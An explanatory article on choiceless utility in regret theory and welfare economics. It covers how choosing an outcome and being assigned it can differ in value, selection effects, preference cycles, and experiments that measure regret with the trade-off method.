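# Choiceless and choice-based utility: the value of an outcome that is assigned and of the same outcome when it is chosen

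## An outcome assigned and the same outcome chosen

Choiceless utility is the utility a person would get from an outcome if they experienced it without having chosen it. The term comes from regret theory, an account of decisions under risk that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. The idea matters most in welfare economics, which judges whether policies leave people better or worse off. Economists there usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, then apply the answer to things nobody chose, such as a tax or a school place assigned by lottery. If choosing an outcome changes how good it is, the answer can be wrong for those cases.

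Take a student who ends up in room 12 of a university residence. In one version of the story a lottery puts her there. In the other she picks room 12 from a list. The room, the rent and the neighbours are identical. What she gets out of living there after the lottery is her choiceless utility for room 12. What she gets out of it after picking it is her utility of the chosen option, which includes anything the picking itself brings: satisfaction at having got her own way, say, or regret when the neighbour turns out to play the drums. The difference between the two, with the student and the room held fixed, is the effect of choosing:

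effect of choosing = utility of the chosen option − choiceless utility

The difference between an outcome's value when it is chosen and when it is assigned may be positive, negative or zero, and its sign may differ between rooms on the list. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, allowed for this in general by letting a person's preferences depend on how a choice comes about and on who makes it.

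### Two meanings of "choice-based utility"

"Choice-based utility" can mean the utility a person feels from an option they picked, but in economics it far more often means a number that an economist infers from somebody's choices, whatever that person feels. "Choiceless" is ambiguous in the same way. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) use "choice-based utility" for utility derived from choices between gambles. Their "choiceless" utility comes from people's own judgments about strength of preference, for instance whether they prefer $10 to $0 more strongly than $110 to $100. The two measurements agreed once the economists allowed for the uneven way people weight probabilities. The experiment compared two ways of measuring the utility of the same sums, not assigned money with chosen money, so this agreement isn't evidence that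 choosing adds nothing to an outcome.

For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was pleasure and pain. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others realised that economists could explain prices and purchases using only the order in which a person ranks things, so any numbers in the right order would serve as utilities. Economists then largely stopped asking about feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called the old notion experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it, and the new one decision utility, meaning the weight the outcome carries in that person's choices. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either one. The toasters have the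 same decision utility for him but different experienced utilities.

The toasters differ in what they do to him, and he chooses both, so the example does not involve assignment. Whether an outcome was assigned or chosen is a separate question from whether an economist measures its utility from choices or without them, so there are four possible cases.

| | Utility inferred from choices | Utility taken from reports |
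|---|---|---|
| A lottery, official or computer assigns the outcome | The student made no choice, so there is nothing to infer from directly. Economists usually borrow the number from the cell below. | The student rates room 12 after the lottery put her there. This estimates choiceless utility. |
| The person chooses the outcome | The student picks room 12 over room 15, so room 12 gets the higher number. This is decision utility. | The student rates room 12 after picking it. This estimates the utility of the chosen option, with any pride or regret included. |

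The effect of choosing is a difference between the two cells on the right, so anyone who wants to measure it ends up asking people how they feel. The answers are hard to use because feelings come in several kinds and last over time, so someone has to decide how to add them up, and because people can report only on what they know about. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, imagine a taxpayer, Norman, who pays an extra $100 that goes to flood victims. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears of the flood and assumes the government wasted it. The tax made him worse off judged by his feelings, but better off judged by his preferences about the world. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither answer satisfactory alone, and favour a theory in which Norman's own preferences determine how much weight his state of mind gets relative to the facts.

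### From choices to welfare

The number in the choices column usually comes from expected utility theory. Write a gamble as a probability p of getting x, and otherwise y. The theory assigns it the value

p × U(x) + (1 − p) × U(y)

where U is the person's utility function, and predicts that the person takes the gamble with the highest value. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. Roughly, the person can compare any two gambles, ranks them without going in circles, does not jump from one ranking to another when a probability shifts by a hair, and does not reverse a ranking when the same third gamble is mixed into both sides.

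An economist can then infer U from choices. Set U($0) = 0 and U($100) = 1, and suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The coin flip's expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so U($40) = ½. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but whatever their values, this person's U rises as much from $0 to $40 as from $40 to $100. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, economists came to agree that U measures differences only in this mathematical sense, and is not the index of goodness that nineteenth-century writers had in mind. U also assigns the same number to $40 regardless of whether the person chose it or what the gamble they turned down would have paid.

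Welfare economics nevertheless uses numbers like these to measure how well off people are. According to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), the standard version assumes that choices reveal a complete and consistent ranking of the alternatives, and that satisfying that ranking is the criterion of welfare. Bernheim and Taubinsky explain that this requires each person to be the best judge of their own well-being, to base those judgments on one stable set of preferences, and to choose accordingly.

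There are good reasons for this approach. With a few observable statistics, such as how far purchases fall when a tax rises, an economist can put a money figure on what the tax costs people. The economist also need not settle what well-being consists of, since each person settles it for themselves. Kahneman and colleagues reject two further arguments that economists have given for leaving feelings out. The first is that nobody can observe feelings. They reply that loudness is also a private sensation, yet psychologists routinely measure it and find that reported loudness rises with physical intensity in much the same way from person to person. The second is that rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel good, so their choices already contain the information. The man with the toasters is an extreme counterexample, and Kahneman and colleagues also find milder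 ones in people with ordinary memories.

Suppose, though, that people are perfectly rational and remember everything. There is still a gap between "she would choose A over B" and "she is better off if someone gives her A rather than B". Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, name the assumption that fills it: menu independence of welfare. Let h(x|X) be how happy a person is with outcome x when X is the menu, the set of options from which she chose it. Menu independence means that

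h(x|X) = h(x|Y)

for any two menus X and Y that both contain x. An assigned outcome is simply a menu with one item on it. So if the assumption holds, room 12 is worth the same to the student whether she picked it from a list or had no alternative, and her choices are a sound guide for the housing office.

A person may meet all three of Bernheim and Taubinsky's conditions and still violate menu independence. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) gives the example of a planner who has to split a sum of money between a woman and a stranger, and who wants to respect the woman's wishes. When she makes the split herself, she always shares. If she shares because she cares about the stranger or about fairness, the planner respects her wishes by sharing too. But she may share because keeping everything would make her feel guilty. When the planner decides, she has little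 or no guilt to avoid, and she may prefer that he give her all the money. She shares whichever motive she has, so a planner who sees only her behaviour cannot tell which it is.

Bernheim and colleagues call this the Non-Comparability Problem. The woman chooses a bundle of money and the feelings that come from having decided. The planner's options are different bundles even when the money is the same. Asking her to choose between deciding and letting someone else decide does not solve the problem, because that is one more choice for which she is responsible. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that observed choices alone, however many there are, cannot rank situations that are imposed on people.

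Kőszegi and Rabin think menu independence is a good enough approximation in many cases, and that economists should doubt it only where they have a specific reason to. An economist can value a cheaper bus fare, for example, without considering guilt. The assumption is more doubtful for decisions about sharing money or about one's own medical care, where feelings about deciding are a large part of what is at stake.

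### What differs between choosing and being assigned

Responsibility is the difference most people think of first. Someone who picks an option can feel proud of it, regret it or feel guilty about it, and can enjoy or dread being in charge. If the drummer next door keeps the student awake, she can blame bad luck if the lottery gave her the room, but she can also blame herself if she picked it.

People who choose usually know the alternatives, so the effect of that knowledge can be mistaken for the effect of responsibility. The student has to read the list to pick from it, so she knows afterwards that room 15 had a balcony, while a lottery winner may never find out. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, the alternatives alone change how happy a person is with an apple. She is happiest eating an apple when nothing else is available. If there is also candy, she eats the candy and is less happy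 than with the apple alone, but she would be even less happy eating the apple while the candy was there. An economist who watched her take the candy would conclude that candy is better for her than an apple, yet she would be better off if someone handed her an apple with no candy in sight.

Friends who learn that the student picked a room far from theirs may draw conclusions about her that they could not draw if a lottery had assigned her the room. Their opinion of her may then make her utility from the room differ between the two versions, even if she has no feelings about the decision itself.

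Knowledge of the alternatives, responsibility for the choice, and the presence of an audience can be studied separately. A student assigned a room by lottery can see the full list of rooms, which gives her the knowledge without the responsibility, and a student who chooses a room can do so in private, which removes the audience. An experiment that changes all three at once may find a real effect, but it will be hard to know what caused it.

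The remaining difference changes nobody's utility at all. It lies in who ends up with the option.

### Tea

Suppose half of a group value a cup of tea at 8, the other half value it at 4, and everyone values coffee at 6. Suppose too that choosing a drink doesn't change how much anyone enjoys it. If people choose their own drinks, those who value tea at 8 take tea and the rest take coffee, so the tea drinkers report an average of 8. If everyone is given tea without being asked, the average is (8 + 4) / 2 = 6.

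Chosen tea beats assigned tea by 2 points, and yet no one in the group enjoys tea any more for having chosen it. The gap is a selection effect: people who choose an option tend to like it more than people who have it handed to them. In general,

observed gap = selection effect + effect of choosing

which here is 2 = 2 + 0. The two parts can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose choosing costs everyone 1 point, through worry about having picked the wrong drink. The same people still take tea, and they now report 7. The observed gap is 1 = 2 − 1, and a researcher who took it for the effect of choosing would get the sign wrong.

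Randomly deciding who gets to choose does not solve this problem if the researcher then compares only the tea drinkers, because those who chose tea are still the tea lovers. Comparing everyone who had a choice with everyone who had none is fairer, but it measures something different. In the earlier case, where choosing does not itself lower utility, the choosers average 7, with half drinking tea at 8 and half drinking coffee at 6. People who get tea regardless average 6. The extra point is a real benefit of letting people choose, but it comes from matching drinks to tastes. A waiter who knew everyone's tastes could provide the same benefit without offering a choice.

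To isolate the effect of choosing, a researcher has to compare people with the same preferences. One way is to ask everybody in advance which drink they would pick, then use a lottery to decide whose pick counts. Tea lovers whose pick counted can then be compared with tea lovers who were assigned tea. Both groups value the tea at 8, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The drawback is that people in the assigned group learn from the question what the alternative was, so they have gone some way towards choosing.

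Another way is to study the same person and the same outcome under both conditions. Bernheim and colleagues did this with divisions of money, which participants sometimes chose and a computer sometimes chose. Participants valued a given division more when the computer picked it and did not show them the alternative. Selection cannot explain that result, since the people are the same. Part of it may come from not knowing the alternative, because merely being aware of a more lucrative one lowered participants' well-being.

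## A tax rise and a lost bet: choiceless utility in regret theory

Loomes and Sugden began writing about regret in April 1981, when both worked at the University of Newcastle. According to Sugden (2015), in *The history of Regret Theory*, Loomes had sketched a new explanation for some puzzling choices between gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reported. In his account, people compare what they got with what they would have got by choosing differently. The comparison hurts or pleases them, and they allow for this when they decide. To work out how much regret reduces the value of an outcome, Loomes and Sugden first needed a measure of the outcome's value without regret.

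Loomes and Sugden wrote C(x) for the choiceless utility of x, the utility a person would get from x without having chosen it. Natural forces might leave no alternative to x, or a dictatorial government might impose it. They meant something closer to the nineteenth-century notion of utility, the pleasure of having a desire satisfied, and they thought people could judge it by introspection. C was therefore not defined through choices, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility.

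Loomes and Sugden's best-known illustration compares losing £100 to an income tax rise, which the person could not have prevented, with losing £100 on a horse. They guessed that most people would find the lost bet more painful, because the bettor could have kept the money by not betting. They also guessed that winning £100 on a horse would please most people more than a £100 tax cut. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, independently reached a very similar theory, arguing that a sum of money may not fully describe what a person ends up with.

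These were guesses, and the two losses differ in other ways. A tax rise makes the neighbours poorer too. The taxpayer may be furious with the government or may approve of how it spends the money, and the bettor has had the excitement of the race. The example explains the idea well but is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

### From choiceless utility to choice

Suppose a person has taken one action and turned down another. Let c be the choiceless utility of what they got, and c' the choiceless utility of what the other action would have given them in the same circumstances. Loomes and Sugden call the utility the person actually experiences modified utility:

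m = c + R(c − c')

R is zero when the two outcomes are equally good, and never falls as c − c' rises. R is normally negative when c' is higher than c, which represents regret. It may be positive when c is higher, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. For the losing bettor, c is the choiceless utility of being £100 down and c' is the choiceless utility of having kept the money. The taxpayer turned nothing down, so no R is added to the choiceless utility of being £100 down.

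The formula assumes that people find out what the other action would have given them. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) reports experiments in which participants tended to choose whichever gamble would keep them from finding out.

Now consider the decision itself, between actions A and B. In a given state of the world, meaning one of the ways things might turn out, let A give choiceless utility a and let B give b. Someone who picked A would experience a + R(a − b), and someone who picked B would experience b + R(b − a). Write d for a − b. The advantage of having picked A in that state is then

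Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Loomes and Sugden assume that people maximise the average of modified utility, weighting each state by its probability. So a person chooses A over B if

p₁ × Q(d₁) + p₂ × Q(d₂) + … > 0

with one term for each state, chooses B if the sum is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero.

The shape of Q determines what an economist can learn from the choice. If Q is a straight line, such as Q(d) = 1.5d, multiplying every d by 1.5 cannot change whether their weighted sum is positive, so the person picks the action with the higher average choiceless utility. This is the expected utility rule with C in place of U, so C is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function and choices between gambles cannot distinguish the two theories.

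Q can be a straight line even for someone who feels regret. If a person never rejoices and loses half a point of utility for every point by which the other action would have been better, then Q(d) = 1.5d. This person may regret many decisions, but makes exactly the same choices as someone who never feels regret.

Loomes and Sugden were more interested in a Q that curves upwards, so that one large difference counts for more than two differences half its size. People with such a Q make some choices that expected utility theory rules out. Economists have since tested for these choices, with mixed results.

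### A sure £40 or a coin flip

Suppose Ruth's choiceless utilities are C(£0) = 0, C(£40) = 5 and C(£100) = 10. She does not rejoice, so R(d) = 0 when d is positive. When d is negative, R(d) = −0.1d², so she minds a large missed gain much more than a small one. She can have £40 for certain, or a coin flip that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
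| Somebody gives her the £40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She chooses the £40 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Somebody gives her the coin flip | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| She chooses the coin flip | 10 | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | 3.75 |

If she takes the £40 and the coin lands heads, she has 5 when she could have had 10, and regret subtracts 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 points. If she takes the coin flip and it lands tails, she has 0 when she could have had 5, and regret subtracts the same amount. On average, choosing lowers the value of either option by 1.25 points.

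Her choice does not reveal this. For the £40 against the coin flip, Q is −7.5 on heads and 7.5 on tails, which averages zero, so she is indifferent. She would also be indifferent if she felt no regret, since both options have an average choiceless utility of 5. An economist who saw her indifference would put U(£40) halfway between U(£0) and U(£100), which is where C(£40) lies. Here the utilities inferred from choices are correct for money Ruth is given, but too high for money she chooses.

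Leo has the same choiceless utilities as Ruth but feels half as much regret, and he also rejoices. His R(d) is 0.05d² when d is positive and −0.05d² when d is negative. For positive d, Ruth's Q is d + 0 + 0.1d² and Leo's is d + 0.05d² + 0.05d². These are equal, so Ruth and Leo make the same choice between any two actions. But if Leo chooses the £40 he gets 3.75 on heads and 6.25 on tails, an average of 5, and the coin flip also averages 5 for him. Having to choose between these options therefore lowers Ruth's average utility by 1.25 but leaves Leo's unchanged, and an economist could not tell which of them was which from any record of their choices between gambles. Their choices between menus might distinguish them, since Sarver (2008) shows that someone who anticipates regret may prefer to have fewer options.

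The match between U and C in Ruth's case depends on the coin being fair. Suppose that C(£20) = 3, and that she can have £20 for certain or a gamble that pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. She is indifferent when

p × Q(7) = (1 − p) × Q(3)

Q(7) is 11.9 and Q(3) is 3.9, so p is about 0.247. An economist who applied expected utility theory on a scale from 0 to 10 would conclude that £20 is worth 2.47 to her, although its choiceless utility is 3. So when Q is curved, recovering C from choices takes more than reading off a probability.

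### Disappointment and blame

The table also assumes that if somebody gives Ruth the coin flip and it lands tails, she feels no worse than if she had been left with nothing. She may well feel worse, because she had hoped for £100. Zeelenberg calls this feeling disappointment. It arises when an outcome falls short of what the person expected, and people typically do not feel responsible for that outcome. Regret arises when a different decision would have turned out better. Ruth could be disappointed by tails whether or not she chose the coin flip, so leaving disappointment out need not distort how much utility she loses by choosing. However, disappointment may make the choiceless utility of a gamble lower than the average of its prizes' choiceless utilities. Loomes and Sugden started a separate paper on disappointment in February 1983, two months after *Regret Theory* appeared.

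A more serious gap is that R depends only on the difference between two outcomes. If two people who value money equally each lose £100 on the same horse, the formula gives them equal regret, even if one studied the horse's form for a week and the other liked the jockey's colours. Sugden (1985), in *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, accepted that regret may also depend on how far people blame themselves for the original decision, and thought that neglecting this was a serious obstacle to developing the theory. Psychologists have found that regret increases with the feeling of responsibility, though according to Zeelenberg some deny that people must feel responsible to feel regret at all.

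Vravosinos (2025), in *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*, adds blame to the formula for situations in which two people's decisions jointly produce the outcome. Each player has a baseline payoff, which plays the part of choiceless utility, and loses

α × (best payoff − [β × blame payoff + (1 − β) × actual payoff])

whenever the bracketed difference is positive. The best payoff is what the player could have got by responding perfectly to the other's action. The blame payoff is what the player would have got if the other had responded perfectly, provided that this is higher than the actual payoff. If it is not, the two are equal. The number α measures how strongly the player feels regret, and β how readily the player blames somebody else.

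In the stag hunt, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 1. Anyone who hunts hare gets 0, and a lone stag hunter loses, say, 1. The lone stag hunter would have got 0 by hunting hare. If the other hunter had joined in, both would have been better off, with 1 each. The loss from regret is therefore α × (0 − [β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−1)]), or α × (1 − 2β). Someone who never blames others (β = 0) loses the full α, someone with β = ¼ loses half of that, and someone with β of ½ or more feels no regret.

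When Vravosinos asked people to imagine having played various games, they reported less regret and more blame where the other player had passed up a move that would have helped both. Those who blamed more also hunted stag more often when they played for real money. Bolton and colleagues had earlier found that, with the chance of being let down held constant, people were more willing to hunt stag with a human partner than when a computer picked the partner's move. The theory would explain this too, since people can blame a human partner who lets them down.

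If having someone to blame changes how a loss feels, a £100 tax and £100 of storm damage may have different choiceless utilities, although Loomes and Sugden treated the dictator and the forces of nature as interchangeable examples of what might assign an outcome.

### Whether regret should count

Loomes and Sugden meant regret theory as a theory of rational choice, but economists found this hard to accept because the theory allows preferences that violate transitivity, the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Before the work on regret began, Loomes had asked Sugden why economists treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality. Sugden answered that there was no real justification for it.

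Ruth's preferences are not transitive. Suppose somebody draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and she can hold one of three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £0 | £40 | £100 |
| G | £40 | £100 | £0 |
| H | £100 | £0 | £40 |

Each ticket offers the same prizes with the same probabilities, so expected utility theory implies that she is indifferent between them. But F is worse than G by 5 points on red and on white, and better by 10 on blue. Since Q(5) = 7.5 and Q(10) = 20, the sum is 20 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 5, and she strictly prefers F to G. By the same arithmetic, she prefers G to H, and H to F. A dealer could offer her the swaps one at a time, charge her a penny for each, and return her to her original ticket.

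Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, defends a person with preferences like these. Ruth's cycle looks inconsistent only if having F is the same thing whatever she turned down for it. She prefers "F, having turned down G" to "G, having turned down F", and "H, having turned down F" to "F, having turned down H". These four situations are all different, so her preferences among them do not contradict each other.

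Sugden argues that economists cannot restore transitivity by writing the regret into the description of the outcome, as in "£40 and regret at missing £100". The proofs and axioms behind expected utility theory, including the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, require that an economist can combine any outcomes into gambles and offer a choice between any two of those gambles. Nobody can offer Ruth a choice between "F, having turned down G" and "F, having turned down H", because what she turns down depends on what she was offered. Bernheim and colleagues met the same difficulty with the woman who shares money with a stranger.

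That defends Ruth's consistency, but a critic can still object to the regret itself. Loomes and Sugden argue that if people do feel regret, taking it into account is not irrational, and ignoring it would leave out a real consequence. In their 2015 review of the theory, Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker admire it as an account of what people do but call such regret voluntary self-harm. The £100 is already gone, and brooding over it makes the bettor worse off. The decision theorist Ronald Howard took a similar view in 1992, in a passage that Zeelenberg quotes. He wrote that preferences should concern only the futures a person faces, and called regret "a bad thought" about futures that did not arrive.

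Much depends on whether regret is voluntary. The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner has argued that people can learn to control the thoughts that produce regret, which would make it an avoidable harm. Jon Elster, a social theorist, holds that emotions are part of being human, so the question of their rationality does not arise. Zeelenberg mentions a relevant puzzle by Roy Sorensen. Someone offers you either $1 or $10, plus a bonus of $100 if you regret your choice. You might take the $1 in the hope of regretting it, but then the bonus would make it a good choice and you would have nothing to regret. At least in that case, people cannot produce regret on purpose, but they may still be able to talk themselves out of it, as Bittner's argument requires.

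Sugden follows David Hume in taking the feeling of regret as given. For Hume, reason can find fault with a belief or a choice of means, but not with a passion, and on this view regret is a passion. But regret tends to come with beliefs, which weakens this defence. Zeelenberg reports that people who feel regret typically think they should have known better. If a bettor had no way of knowing that the horse would lose, that thought is false, and Hume would allow reason to correct it. Correcting it might also relieve some of the pain. Someone who merely wishes they had the £100 makes no such mistake.

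Zeelenberg argues that the question of rationality applies to what people do with regret. Acting on anticipated regret can be rational if people predict it accurately. The studies Zeelenberg reviews show both good and doubtful results. People prompted to think about the regret that might follow unsafe sex took fewer risks over the next five months. Shoppers prompted to think about regret were more likely to pay extra for a well-known brand, and negotiators who anticipated regret became tougher and reached fewer agreements. Even the shoppers may have bought protection against feeling foolish later, and whether they paid too much for it depends on how bad they would really have felt.

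A different defence is that regret teaches people to choose better. Bourgeois-Gironde (2009), in *Regret and the rationality of choices*, calls it a rational emotion for this reason. In one experiment, participants picked one of two wheels of fortune and then saw what both had paid. Over many rounds, healthy participants learned to avoid regret, while patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, did not seem to take it into account. However, when other researchers offered lotteries to patients with damage in that region, the patients chose more consistently than healthy people and took no more risks. Regret seems to help people learn from repeated decisions, and perhaps to make single ones less consistent. Neither result settles whether people should give weight to regret in a decision they make only once and have nothing to learn from.

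Even if Bleichrodt and Wakker are right that Ruth would be wiser not to feel regret, she still gets 3.75 from the £40 if she chooses it and 5 if somebody gives it to her. A planner who cares about how she feels therefore has a reason to decide for her, and since she is indifferent between the £40 and the coin flip, it does not matter which one she gets. A planner who discounts the regret as a mistake would say that the £40 is worth 5 to her either way, and would use C to measure her welfare even when she chooses for herself.

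## Measuring choiceless utility from choices between gambles

Ruth's indifference about the £20 gave the wrong value for C because her Q, the function that turns a difference in choiceless utility into a preference for one action over another, was curved. An economist who does not know the shape of Q can still recover C by asking questions in which Q cancels out. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe devised such questions in 1996, calling them the trade-off method, to measure utility under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (*A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, 2010) showed that the same questions work for regret theory and put them to students in Barcelona.

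### Steps of equal utility

Imagine that a student is about to roll a die and has to choose between two gambles:

| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | €20 | €17 |
| Riskier gamble | x | €13 |

The riskier gamble pays €4 less on an even number, so she will want x to be more than €20. The researcher looks for the x at which she is indifferent, and calls it x₁. According to regret theory, her indifference means that

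½ × Q(C(x₁) − C(€20)) + ½ × Q(C(€13) − C(€17)) = 0

Q treats gains and losses symmetrically, so that Q(−d) = −Q(d). The equation therefore becomes

Q(C(x₁) − C(€20)) = Q(C(€17) − C(€13))

Since Q always rises, the two sides can be equal only if the differences inside the brackets are equal. So moving from €20 to x₁ adds as much choiceless utility as moving from €13 to €17.

The researcher then replaces the €20 with x₁ and asks again. The safer gamble pays x₁ on odd and €17 on even, and the riskier one pays x₂ on odd and €13 on even. By the same argument, the move from x₁ to x₂ adds as much as the move from €13 to €17. The steps from €20 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are therefore equal in choiceless utility, and the researcher can establish this without knowing the shape of Q. Each further round adds another step of the same size.

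The two probabilities need not be equal. If an odd number had a probability of one in three, Q(C(x₁) − C(€20)) would be twice Q(C(€17) − C(€13)). The steps would be longer but still equal to each other, because the right-hand side is the same in every round.

Bleichrodt and colleagues used a computer to offer students a series of choices that narrowed the range for x₁, since people find it hard to say exactly when they are indifferent. In one example, a student turns down the riskier gamble when x is €26, takes it at €46 and at €36, and turns it down at €31 and at €34. The computer then records €35.

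Fifty-five students from Pompeu Fabra University took part, in individual sessions that lasted almost an hour. Each received €15, and six of them, drawn at random, also played one of their choices for real money. Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped one student who had not understood the task. With even chances, the other 54 gave these average amounts:

| Amount | €20 | €28.50 | €36.60 | €44.50 | €52.90 | €61.30 |
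|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The researchers set the values 0 and 1 by convention, and the equal steps determine the rest. The steps range only from €7.90 to €8.50, so C is almost a straight line. An extra €8 adds about as much choiceless utility to a prize of €50 as to a prize of €20. The students also answered a set of questions with a one-in-three chance, in which the other prizes were €16 and €11. These steps were longer, and the chain ended at €93.30, but C was again almost straight.

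No student demanded exactly the same extra amount in every round, which would have produced a straight line without any thought about utility. Nor did the students seem to inflate their early answers to get better gambles later. When the computer repeated the first question at the end of the chain, they gave much the same answer.

The averages are more reliable than any one student's curve. Eighteen students had a C that flattened significantly in both sets of questions, but the curvature in one set did not predict the curvature in the other (the correlation was −0.13). An economist could not rely on a student's answers from a single session to estimate how much good €50 would do that student.

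The steps are also oddly long. With even chances, each step should add as much choiceless utility as the move from €13 to €17, so the €8.50 above €20 would add only as much as the €4 above €13. The median student's figure was €6, which is less extreme but still more than €4. For regret theory to explain this, C would have to climb quite steeply below €17, bend sharply, and then continue in a straight line to €61.30. It seems more likely that students disliked the €13 for some reason that regret theory leaves out. If that dislike was equally strong in every round, it made all the steps longer by the same proportion, and they are still equal to one another.

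### The shape of Q

With equal steps in hand, Bleichrodt and colleagues could measure Q as well. They set Q to 1 for a difference of one step. Then they offered a choice between gambles of this form, here with the average amounts from the table:

| | Probability ¾ | Probability ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with the better top prize | €52.90 | €20 |
| Gamble with the better low prize | €44.50 | z |

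The two top prizes are one step apart. If z makes the student indifferent, then

¾ × 1 = ¼ × Q(C(z) − C(€20))

so Q(C(z) − C(€20)) is 3. If Q were a straight line, z would have to be three steps above €20, which is €44.50. On average the students needed only two steps, or about €36.60. A difference of two steps therefore counted three times as much as a difference of one, which is the upward curve that Loomes and Sugden had assumed. Bleichrodt and colleagues repeated this with other probabilities and with both chains of amounts. By their measure of the area under the curve, Q curved upwards for 37 students and downwards for 4 in one set of questions, and for 41 and 5 in the other.

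Prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities, offers another possible explanation. A student who feels no regret but treats a chance of ¾ as if it were ⅔ would also be indifferent when z is two steps above €20. To tell the theories apart, Bleichrodt and colleagues used even chances. Regret theory then predicts that z will be exactly one step above €20, while prospect theory predicts a lower z if people underweight an even chance. The average z was €25.90 in one set of questions, where regret theory predicted €26.70, and €30.70 in the other, where it predicted €32.20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

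This supports regret theory less than it seems to. Before making the comparison, Bleichrodt and colleagues removed seven students whose z was too far from the prediction, on the grounds that they did not behave as regret theory requires. With those students included, the gap in the one-in-three questions was significant on one of two statistical tests. The answers also fit a version of prospect theory in which people treat an even chance as 0.47, a distortion smaller than most studies find but not implausible.

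The upward curve may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2007), an earlier draft, reported a different experiment with 82 students in Rotterdam. The prizes began at €200, and in the part that measured Q the computer varied the probabilities instead of the prizes until each student was indifferent. After exclusions, mostly of students who were extremely averse to risk, 56 remained. For the median student, a difference of two steps counted only 1.53 times as much as a difference of one, so Q curved downwards at first and upwards only for larger differences. One check on the theory also failed clearly, with an indifference probability of 0.74 instead of about 0.6. The draft suggests that students may have started from a fifty-fifty chance and adjusted too little. By 2010 the researchers had switched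 to varying the prizes, partly because small mistakes in a probability can greatly distort Q.

### Do people choose as regret theory predicts?

Before anybody measured Q, economists tested regret theory by looking for choices that other theories rule out. Suppose that Ruth draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Option A gives her a 30% chance of £100, and option B gives her a 60% chance of £40. The organiser can arrange the winning numbers so that they overlap:

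| Ticket | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £40 | £40 | £0 |

or so that they do not:

| Ticket | 1–30 | 31–90 | 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £40 | £0 |

The chances of winning each prize are the same in both tables, so expected utility theory and prospect theory predict the same choice in both, but regret theory does not. When the numbers overlap, Ruth compares £100 with £40 on tickets 1–30 and £40 with nothing on tickets 31–60. Both differences are 5 points of choiceless utility, so she is indifferent. When they do not overlap, the sum for A is 0.3 × Q(10) − 0.6 × Q(5) = 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. She chooses A because she cares a great deal about the chance of ending up with nothing when she could have had £100.

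Economists call this a juxtaposition effect. Loomes (1988), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Prospects*, reported a new test of such rearrangements, and the results favoured regret theory. In 1989 and 1991, Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer reported preference cycles of the kind regret theory predicts.

But the tables also differ in that B's £40 fills two columns when the numbers overlap and only one when they do not. Someone who favours prizes that appear in more columns will like B more in the overlapping table, and so will move towards A in the other one, as Ruth does, without feeling any regret. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*, tested the two explanations separately in an experiment and concluded that this habit, which they called event-splitting, was largely responsible for the apparent juxtaposition effects in earlier experiments.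 Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects*, supported them with an experiment in which only some participants had complete information about the gambles. In a later paper, Humphrey notes that either event-splitting or the way the experimenters framed the choices might also explain the preference cycles.

Sugden's finding against the early evidence for the theory is more persuasive because the theory was his. The finding does not apply to the Barcelona experiment. Every gamble there had two events and paid a different prize in each, so no prize filled more columns in one gamble than in another.

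Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, repeated the Barcelona procedure with a larger and more varied group. They recruited participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,004 completed the survey. A third chose between gambles for money they might receive, and another third chose between gambles for imaginary sums. The rest imagined that they had a rare illness and chose between treatments that would give them different numbers of months to live.

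Andersson and colleagues removed 312 people who chose plainly inferior gambles or demanded implausibly large prizes to take a risk, and another 219 who could not answer questions about the task after two attempts. They also removed those whose answers implied that Q does not always rise. They could study regret in the remaining 312 people, fewer than a third of those who had finished.

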